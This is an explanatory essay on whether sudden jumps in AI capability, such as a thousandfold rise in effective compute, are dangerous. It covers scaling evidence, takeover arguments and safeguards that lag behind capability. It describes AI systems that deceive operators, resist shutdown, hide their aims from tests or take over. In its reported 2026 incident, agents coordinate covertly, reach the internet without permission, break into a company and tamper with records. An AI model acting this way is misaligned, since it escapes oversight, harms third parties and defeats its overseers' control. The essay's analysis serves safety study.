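# Are sudden large jumps in AI capability dangerous in themselves, and is a thousandfold rise in effective compute such a jump?

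## What a capability jump is and how effective compute measures it

A capability jump is a large rise in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, either over a short time or between one tested system and the next. Some researchers and AI companies think such a rise would be dangerous even if research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend) were going well, because testing, safeguards and institutions need time to catch up. The best-known number associated with this concern is a thousandfold rise in "effective compute" within one year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included that number in its safety policy in October 2024 and replaced it in 2026. How large a capability jump that would be depends on what effective compute measures and how well it measures it.

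### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which a thousand of those chips would need about a year to perform. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold every year since 2010.

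Developers keep buying more compute because of regularities called scaling laws. As a training run uses more compute, the model's loss (its error in predicting data) falls along a fairly smooth curve, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a general score of model capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP raises the score about as much as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵.

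Better methods also raise capability, and effective compute combines their effect with that of more chips in a single measure. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research institute Epoch AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. Suppose a developer trains its next model on ten times as many chips for the same length of time, using new algorithms that need only a third of the compute to reach a given performance. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 10 × 3 = 30. With the old algorithms, the developer would have needed 30 times the original compute to build an equally good model.

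Each tenfold rise adds about the same amount of capability, so it makes sense to count growth in factors of ten, and a thousandfold rise is three of them. A developer could achieve that rise with a thousand times as many chips and the same algorithms, with the same chips and algorithms a thousand times as efficient, or with about 32 times as many chips and algorithms about 32 times as efficient. The definition treats all three as the same, which is one of its weaker points.

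### Total change, time and step size

A "jump" can mean the total change in capability, the time the change takes, or the step size, which is the difference in effective compute between one tested system and the next. The step size can vary even when the total and the time stay the same. Suppose a company raises effective compute a thousandfold in a year. If it trains five systems in turn, each with four times the effective compute of the last, and tests each one before training the next, the largest untested step is 4x. If it instead spends the year on a single training run, that step is 1,000x. Had the single run taken five years, the change would have been slower, but testers would still have no intermediate systems to examine.

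*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, is the most systematic attempt to say when a step is abnormally large. It defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation" and measures it in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by two units a year and a new invention takes it from 600 to 800 within five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts recorded only discontinuities of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large.

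Of the 38 historical trends the project examined, 20 contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 contained a large one. Nuclear weapons raised the energy per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 raised the speed of messages by more than 2,000 years' worth. Many of the other cases have little data behind them. AI Impacts judged that only ten events had produced a large discontinuity that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and Grace (2020), reporting on the same research, added five clear ones of between ten and a hundred years. The project chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share with discontinuities is closer to an upper bound than to a base rate for technology in general.

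Two of the trends concern AI, and neither included a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. One is the performance of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other is image labelling, where AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare with those of AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 helped to start the present wave of AI.

By this standard a thousandfold rise in effective compute is small. The number of years it represents is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the usual yearly scaleup (the factor by which effective compute grows each year). That is about 1.9 years at 35x a year, the past rate that Anthropic used when it set its threshold, and about 3.1 years at 9x a year, a slower rate from the later debate over speed limits on AI progress. Those figures assume the rise happens all at once. AI Impacts subtracts the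 time that has passed, so a thousandfold rise spread over a year would count as 0.9 or 2.1 years. A single step worth ten years would require effective compute to rise about 3.5 billion times if the usual rate is 9x a year, or nearly three quadrillion times if it is 35x.

Progress can be dangerous even if it doesn't count as a jump. Jumps are measured in years of earlier progress, so the faster a field is already moving, the larger a step must be to count as one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a commentary on Tom Davidson's forecasts, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but still unsafe to ski.

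Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world economic output instead. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued for a slow "takeoff", the passage from AI with little influence on the world to AI with an overwhelming one. His criterion, as quoted by AI Impacts, is that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, output would double in a single year without first doubling over a complete four-year interval. Growth would then reach 100% a year without first averaging about 19% a year for four years.

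We can't calculate from a thousandfold rise in effective compute alone whether Christiano's test is met, because the result depends on how much the new systems produce and how quickly firms adopt them. The test can also indicate a sudden jump when no step in the technology was abrupt. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which the AI-driven part of the economy grows steadily from a very small base. That part barely affects world output until just before it dominates, and output then doubles within a year. The test is useful for judging how much time society has, but much less so for judging how much more capable one system is than the last.

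### How well effective compute measures progress

Effective compute combines the computing power of chips, which are fairly easy to count, with the gain from better algorithms and data, which has to be inferred. Published estimates of that gain differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a much-used figure of about 3x a year, meaning that the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, including a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues is 6x, and the Epoch AI post gives 10x as its author's best guess when post-training (the further training that follows a model's main run) is included. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research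 Institute (MIRI), though its author expects about 20x for the coming year.

The last column of the table shows how many years of progress a thousandfold rise in effective compute would represent if each estimate is multiplied by fourfold yearly growth in training compute.

| Source | Yearly gain | Stated range | Years in a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.5–64x | 2.8 |
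| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1–50x | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2–50x | 1.9 |
| MIRI, author's expectation | 20x | 2–200x | 1.6 |
| MIRI, figure in the title | 60x | none given | 1.3 |

A twentyfold disagreement about the yearly gain in effective compute changes the estimated time to a thousandfold rise only from 2.8 years to 1.3, because that time depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. The disagreement matters more when deciding whether a company has passed a thousandfold rise in a given year, because two honest assessors could look at the same models and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

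Some of the spread in the estimates is noise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute, and Epoch AI notes that a naive annual rate from that pair would be 5¹², or over 200 million. The estimates also differ because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match someone else's existing model. A developer can catch up partly by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the compute. But as Epoch AI points out, distillation does not take a developer past the best existing model, and a jump is by definition a move past it. The high estimates are therefore poor evidence of how fast the frontier can move.

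Effective compute is also hard to measure because the gain from an algorithm can depend on how much compute is used with it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and measured how much extra compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10x. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM was 7.9x at an easy performance target and 29x at a harder one.

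When the team extended those curves to the amount of compute used for training in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers increased efficiency about 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data increased it another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress that the team could reconstruct. Much of the apparent progress from a steady stream of inventions may instead come from a couple of old ideas whose benefits grew with training compute.

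The measured gain then depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the network works on each input. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x throughout when measured against ordinary transformers. A related problem arises with tasks that older methods could barely do at all, which are the ones that people worried about jumps care about most. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found a 44x gain on image classification, warns that for such tasks the same calculation gives an astronomical number without much meaning.

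The effect of scale seems well supported, but its size is much less certain. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numerical values), a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for such an effect in data on published models and found it negligible. But such data cannot easily separate better algorithms from bigger budgets, because the two grew together, whereas Gundlach and colleagues varied them deliberately. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also puts the transformer's benefit at 10–50x at large scale, and reports that some other innovations help little or even hurt when compute is scarce.

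How much capability a thousandfold rise in effective compute adds may depend on whether it comes from better algorithms or more training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the usual assumption as C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. It compares this with a deliberately extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them. If A and T both equal 100, C is 10,000 under either formula. If the algorithms then become a thousand times better while training compute stays the same, the usual formula gives 10 million, but the alternative gives 10,000 until training compute grows. Reality presumably lies in between. According to the same paper, researchers may also have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, in which case researchers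 short of chips might find other kinds.

Effective compute is also a poor measure of newer ways of improving models. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, the main run on large amounts of data, because scaling laws describe that stage and because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. According to Epoch AI, companies publish too little about the compute this takes for outsiders to work out a trend. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about as much on some mathematics and science tests as a tenfold rise in pre-training compute would have brought. They also need more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it runs. When a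 model does better because its user lets it think for longer, its effective compute stays the same because its training hasn't changed.

### What a thousandfold buys

Given these troubles, it makes sense to measure what models can do as well as what went into them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score drawn from many benchmarks, or standard tests. One benchmark is no use for long comparisons, since weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all near 100%. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, therefore fitted 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to one equation:

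score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a number for how sharply scores on that benchmark climb with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit can place an early model and a recent one on the same scale even if nobody ever gave them the same test. (Epoch publishes the ECI with different units; the figures here are in those of the original paper.)

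To measure how compute affects capability, the team compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, where algorithms and data stayed the same. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. A tenfold rise in compute therefore adds about 0.39 units, and a thousandfold rise adds about 1.16. That is slightly more than the 1.05-unit gap between the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and GPT-5, which scores 2.65.

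The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so a thousandfold rise equals 2.1 years of progress, within the range of 1.9 to 3.1 years that the assumed scaleups gave. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama generations, and that alone moves the answer between 1.5 and 2.5 years. Ho and colleagues also found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 0.35 units a year to 0.69. At the later pace, a thousandfold rise equals only 1.7 years of progress.

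Time horizons are easier for most people to picture than index units. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure using mainly software tasks. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track the logarithm of METR's horizons closely (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion, a tenfold rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon about four times, and a thousandfold rise about 70 times. The thousandfold rise would take AI from one-hour tasks to 70-hour tasks, which is nearly two working weeks. Ho and colleagues call this reading of their scores fairly speculative, and it assumes that the relation holds beyond the models it was based on.

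Measures of output can also miss important changes. Testers would notice at once if one new model stood far above the rest, but a change in the pace of progress is harder to tell from chance. In simulations with moderate noise, researchers could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but they also got false alarms in 38% of the runs where nothing had changed. A single score also averages over skills that need not improve together. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on one that asks them to locate photographs. A model could therefore improve greatly at one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, without its overall score looking unusual.

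## Why sudden jumps are said to be dangerous whatever the state of alignment

People who warn about capability jumps make two different claims. The weaker claim is that developers test their alignment methods on the systems they have, so when a much more capable system arrives, they no longer know whether the methods work. Better alignment research could in principle solve this problem. The stronger claim is that a jump does harm even if the new system does exactly what its developers want, because the rest of society is not ready for it. Anyone who thinks jumps are dangerous whatever the state of alignment has to defend the stronger claim.

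### When safety tests stop applying

The best-known argument that a jump would invalidate earlier safety tests comes from Nate Soares, an alignment researcher at MIRI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that at some point an AI system will begin to do well in fields far removed from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will fail at the same time. He calls this a "sharp left turn". His precedent for such a broad gain in ability is humans, who reached the Moon although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering.

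His explanation is that training shapes abilities more reliably than goals. Many kinds of task reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, and those habits share a simple logical structure, much as the same arithmetic applies to apples and coins. A system that practises enough tasks will tend to acquire them. But a system can be skilled at reaching many different goals, and he sees no comparable force drawing its goals towards the ones its developers intended. A system that skilfully pursues almost any goal also has a reason to resist shutdown, since it couldn't pursue that goal once it was off.

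His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, and it worked through hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception rather than beginning to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

Soares also describes an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains its systems in video games. The systems learn to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff, who have tested honestly but only on less capable systems, conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system's capabilities suddenly jump. Its skill at judging situations realistically carries over to its new abilities, but its acceptance of shutdown does not, and it begins to deceive its operators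 when that is useful.

The turn depends on whether an AI system's intelligence becomes general enough to be dangerous, as human intelligence is and chimpanzee intelligence isn't. It does not require the system to improve itself, or any particular increase in compute. If this is right, a thousandfold rise in effective compute could be harmless and a much smaller one could be disastrous, depending on how capable the system already was.

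The argument relies heavily on the analogy with evolution, which is a single case. A commenter on the post points out that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so the analogy can't by itself show that a given method will fail. Soares grants that developers, unlike evolution, can foresee the problem and change the training. Others reply that humans pulled ahead of other animals through culture, an advantage that AI systems built within human culture could not gain a second time. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems, though its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

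The prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he concedes that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He could be persuaded by a better technical understanding of intelligence, or by systems passing certain levels of capability without a turn, but he does not specify those levels. So a developer can't tell from good test results whether a turn lies ahead.

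### The first system able to take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that doesn't depend on how training generalises. As long as AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, developers can find and correct their faults. At some point a system will be strong enough to succeed if it tries to take over. Nobody can practise handling that system beforehand, because no earlier one will have had a real chance of taking over.

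This problem exists however slowly capability rises. If yesterday's system could not have killed everyone and today's could, that difference matters even if the gain in ability was tiny. A jump affects how much developers have been able to learn by then. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum question that collects replies to the book ("FOOM" is slang for sudden, runaway self-improvement), includes Paul Christiano's view on this. He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures.

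The smaller the step to the first system able to take over, the closer its predecessor comes to being a rehearsal for it. If the step is a fourfold increase in effective compute, the predecessor could complete tasks a little under half as long as the new system can, by the conversion that Ho and colleagues derived from METR's time horizons. That is not a true rehearsal, but it is far closer than after a thousandfold increase, when the predecessor's tasks would be about a seventieth as long.

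Small steps also let people use each generation of AI to help align or control the next. The philosopher William MacAskill objects to the book on this ground in a passage quoted in the same forum question. He describes people first aligning or controlling systems slightly below human level, then using those systems to help with human-level ones, and so on upwards. A jump removes the intermediate helpers along with the intermediate tests, and may leave people relying on a helper too weak to notice what the new system is doing.

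### What a continuous rise would help with

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, expects a long, continuous progression from present systems to any that could take over. For instance, he expects some AI systems to match a single top hacker, and others a leading team of hackers, before any can attack as well as a hostile government. He doubts that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely after a single 16-hour training run, as happens in a scenario in the book. If methods are failing, he expects a series of increasingly damaging failures, starting with things like leaks of private data. He therefore expects developers to have warnings before any catastrophic failure, though he does not predict that they will prevent one.

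An important reply to Barak is that systems above some capability level X might be able to hide their aims from every test, while takeover might become possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study dishonest systems only below X, and would have to hope that their findings held up to Y. The dishonest systems they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding. Barak thinks a system is unlikely to care only about takeover and be content to wait for a later generation to carry it out. If the tendency to act covertly grows gradually from one model to the next, he expects developers to notice it in time.

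An incident in July 2026 gives some support to both sides. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of its own agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. This was serious covert misbehaviour by systems that could not take over the world, much as Barak expects, but investigators can only count the attempts at concealment that failed.

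Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* explains what would change if AI capability rose continuously. He compares two cliffs on a graph. One is a true break, where the line jumps from one value to another with nothing in between. The other looks the same from a distance but is only very steep, so there are always systems partway up, such as ones that have begun to deceive their operators but are still bad at it. In that case, developers can run deception tests throughout training as "tripwires" and slow down or stop if the results worsen. They get more than one attempt at alignment, and they can use a system about as capable as themselves to help align its successor. OpenAI has drawn a similar contrast between continuous and discontinuous worlds.

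Continuity makes these things possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do them. One commenter asks about a system that goes from the intelligence of a preschool child to superintelligence (ability far beyond that of any human) in 24 hours. Its progress would be continuous, but the developers would gain nothing from the intermediate systems. Kulveit replies that they still could, if they had oversight fast enough to halt the training. Another commenter makes the general point that a continuous change is as bad as a discontinuous one once it happens faster than people can observe it and act.

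Gradual changes can still lead to sudden failures. In the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster either held back the hot gas or let it through, with little in between. An alignment method could fail just as suddenly after a modest increase in capability. The weaker claim, that earlier tests are worth less the larger the untested step, is still sound. But taking small steps doesn't make those tests sufficient, and it helps only if developers stop to check for problems.

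Some dangers also remain even if AI capability grows continuously. Kulveit describes a world in which developers align each human-level system almost perfectly, yet humanity still ends up powerless and unable to understand what is going on.

### Harm from systems that do what their developers want

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the fullest case that sudden jumps in AI capability are dangerous even if AI systems are aligned. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. AI takeover is one of the dangers they list, but most of the others would remain even if AI systems were perfectly obedient.

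Their argument is based on research effort, measured by how many human researchers would be needed to do the same work. They estimate that AI research effort will grow at least 25x a year once it matches the human total, because models become about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability and companies have about 2.5 times as much hardware to run them on. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Making a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in total research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and AI research effort growing at 25x a year would reach that in about three years. Their result shows how a gain in AI could spread to weapons, medicine and industry, but it doesn't show what a thousandfold rise in effective compute would do, because the figures are for research effort.

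To give a sense of the speed, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that decade, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

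The stronger claim rests mainly on the idea that the danger comes from different parts of the world moving at different speeds. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen faster. But when technology speeds up, people still need time to think, argue and learn, and elections and court cases still take as long as they did. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration", and suggest imagining the twentieth century with its real technology but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

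Biology provides the clearest case. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Faster design therefore helps an attacker more. A model that can help make a pathogen might also appear before the safeguards that stop people from misusing it. Such a model would be aligned in the ordinary sense of doing what its user asked. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar case about small autonomous drones, which are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. They estimate that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.

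Obedient AI could also help a few people to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a ruler with a loyal automated army and civil service would no longer face that risk. Successful alignment makes this danger worse because it makes the machines loyal. Checks on power fail once someone can vastly out-think and out-manoeuvre everyone else. Chan and colleagues add that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that a company or faction with secret access to the best systems could use them to win over key decision-makers.

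The expectation of such a lead can be dangerous before anyone has it. If one country seems about to pull far ahead, its rivals may decide to attack or sabotage it while they still can. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a nuclear power that develops an effective missile defence and could then strike first without fear of retaliation. Governments also have much less time to negotiate, and to check that the other side is keeping its word, when the balance of power changes suddenly than when it changes slowly. However, rivals can only act in advance if they see the jump coming.

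Slow institutions make these dangers harder to manage. Chan and colleagues observe that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments would have to begin before the dangerous systems existed. But governments usually legislate once a problem is visible. Preparing for abilities nobody has yet demonstrated is reasonable, but it means spending money and political effort on threats that may never appear.

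Chan and colleagues describe another danger, which complicates the division between the weaker and stronger claims. Citing evidence they call preliminary, they argue that AI systems doing AI research could compress years of advances into months. As people take less part in that research, they have fewer chances to notice problems, and they lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also corrupt the training of its successors. Good alignment at the start of a jump therefore doesn't guarantee it at the end, particularly if AI systems have done most of the research in between.

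### How far safeguards fall behind

A simple model shows how the pace of progress combines with adaptation lag, the time that safeguards take to catch up. Let *s* be the yearly scaleup, and suppose that today's safeguards are adequate for the systems of *L* years ago. The gap between the newest systems and the ones the safeguards can handle is

gap = s^L

If effective compute grows 35x a year, which is Anthropic's figure, safeguards that lag by half a year leave a gap of √35, or about 6x. If progress doubles in speed, two years' growth happens in one, so effective compute grows 35 × 35 = 1,225x a year, slightly more than a thousandfold. The same half-year lag then leaves a gap of 35x.

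| Yearly scaleup | 1-month lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 1.2x | 1.7x | 3x | 9x |
| 35x | 1.3x | 2.4x | 5.9x | 35x |
| 1,000x | 1.8x | 5.6x | 32x | 1,000x |
| 1,225x | 1.8x | 5.9x | 35x | 1,225x |

When the gap in effective compute grows from 6x to 35x, the gap in capability only doubles, because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. The newest systems could then complete tasks about nine times as long as those the safeguards were ready for, instead of about three times. The table shows nothing special about the thousandfold mark. To hold the gap at 6x when progress doubles in speed, people would have to prepare safeguards in three months rather than six. That may be realistic for a software filter, but it usually isn't for a vaccine or a new law.

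Faster growth could also widen the gap between rivals. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If effective compute grows 35x a year, that is a gap of about 3.3x. At 1,225x a year it is nearly 11x, if the followers still take four months to catch up. The larger lead might frighten competitors who could live with the smaller one.

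The model assumes that effective compute rises smoothly. If it rises in a single large step instead, the size of the step determines the size of the gap, and the lag in safeguards affects only how long people are exposed to it. Suppose a company releases a system with a thousand times the effective compute of the last one, and progress then stops. The gap is 1,000x on the first day, however quickly safeguards follow, and a lag of half a year leaves it open for half a year. Developers can reduce the exposure by holding a system back until safeguards are ready, but companies often use new systems internally before releasing them, which can also be risky.

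Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the comparison in a more general form:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, C_control is people's capacity to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems, and G is the gap between the two at time t. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. In the lag model, a special case, both quantities are logarithms of effective compute and the gap is L × log *s*. That gap is constant while the pace *s* and the lag L are constant, and it widens if progress speeds up or safeguards take longer to arrive.

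The general formula is useful mainly for avoiding mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin of safety, and that a constant gap may have been unsafe all along. A new system may also arrive before anyone has revised the safeguards and cause no trouble, because existing restrictions already cover what it can do. They conclude that acceleration is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, by which they mean human extinction or a permanent loss on a similar scale. They acknowledge that the formula cannot measure any of this, because there is no common scale for capability and control. The lag model produces numbers only by assuming such a scale. A single total could also hide a fatal weakness, such as a lack of defences against engineered diseases despite excellent cyber defences.

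### Is the jump itself the danger?

Past cases count against the idea that jumps are inherently harmful. The transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons were both among the largest discontinuities that AI Impacts found, but only nuclear weapons could destroy cities. In AI, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse reckon that in some ways this achieved what would have taken experimenters millions of years. This enormous gain has led to no known disaster. AlphaFold is a narrow system, and predicting the shape of a protein gives nobody control over an army or a power grid.

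The danger of a jump depends as much on where it starts as on how large it is. If a thousandfold rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon about 70 times, a system that can do one-minute tasks would progress to tasks of a little over an hour, which would be impressive but probably not dangerous. A system that can do tasks that take a skilled person a full working day would progress to tasks of 70 working days, or more than three months. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems already complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. The same thousandfold rise is therefore much more worrying now than it would have been a few years ago.

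Defence can speed up as well. In cybersecurity, where most of the work is digital, attackers and defenders can both use AI, and Chan and colleagues think threats and protections could keep pace with each other. Even there, human organisations may be slow to act on what their AI systems find. AI could also speed up alignment research, and a gain in a field where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable. It is uncertain whether all this would be enough. One critic of Kulveit points out that defenders must protect against engineered diseases, attacks on the power grid, information warfare and much else. The critic thinks people would probably survive most single failures, but that two or three together could be disastrous. Defenders also have to obey the law and work out how far to trust their own AI. Military officers, for example, are unlikely to let an AI check the source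 code of nuclear weapons systems for flaws.

Chan and colleagues give other reasons why a jump might do less damage than people fear. AI systems could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in everything else, which would leave more time to respond. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval before it could change much in the physical world. These delays would slow the development of new weapons as well as vaccines, but they would not slow someone who used AI to persuade officials or break into computers.

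A gradual rise in AI capability can end just as badly as a sudden jump. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how people might hand over one task after another to AI, each time for good reasons and with no single step looking alarming, until they had little influence left. They claim that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with faster progress, but not that faster progress is worse overall, since it could bring cures and prosperity sooner.

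This leaves a narrower but still serious claim. A large jump is dangerous when the resulting system can cause great harm, protection depends on people or physical goods that cannot move faster, and someone uses the system before that protection is in place. Alignment removes part of the danger by making the system do what its developers want. But those developers, their customers or a thief may still want something harmful, and alignment does not speed up physical protections such as vaccine production.

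## GPT-2 to GPT-4: large increases in compute taken in steps

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI increased the training compute of its leading language model about 10,000-fold, and no catastrophe followed. This does not show that large increases are safe, because the rise took four years, came in several steps, and began with a system that could barely finish a page of text.

### How large the steps were

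Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the training of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's data on training clusters lists 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, published on 28 May 2020, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, published on 15 March 2023. The GPT-4 figure must be an outside estimate, because OpenAI kept the model's size, hardware and training compute secret.

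The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of effective compute. It adjusts training compute for a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, the widely used figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

| Step | Rise in training compute | Time between releases | Rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 155x | 15 months | about 600x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68x | 34 months | about 1,500x |
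| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 10,500x | 49 months | about 900,000x |

Neither step reached a thousandfold in training compute. In effective compute, the second step probably did, but it took nearly three years. The first step was much faster, at about 170x a year, though still well short of a thousandfold in one year. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress would raise all the figures in the last column. At the 6x a year that Ho and colleagues estimate, the first step also passes a thousandfold, but not within a year.

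OpenAI also built other models between its numbered releases, so the largest untested step was smaller than the gap between two numbered releases. One of these models, GPT-3.5, was behind the first version of ChatGPT, which let OpenAI study how the public used a model stronger than GPT-3 before it released GPT-4.

Other companies also trained models that used amounts of compute between those of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, from October 2021, used 2.8 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, used 2.9 times as much as Megatron-Turing NLG, and GPT-4 used 8.4 times as much as PaLM. The largest of these steps for the field as a whole was about eightfold. The smaller steps affect how much warning the world had, but OpenAI's staff could not run their own tests on a rival's unreleased model.

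GPT-3 looks less abrupt by the same standard. In 2017 DeepMind trained two versions of its Go-playing program AlphaGo with more than 10²³ FLOP each. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that this was over ten times the compute of any earlier model. Google's chatbot Meena reached a similar scale in 2020, a few months before GPT-3. GPT-3 used at most about three times as much compute as any of these models. The AlphaGo models, which could only play Go, were the more abrupt step.

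### What changed at each step

GPT-2 could write poetry and several coherent paragraphs of prose. When asked for more, it often produced non sequiturs or gibberish, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). GPT-3 was far better at writing but still poor at reasoning. It scored 9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI's page of test results for the model, *GPT-3 175B (davinci)*.

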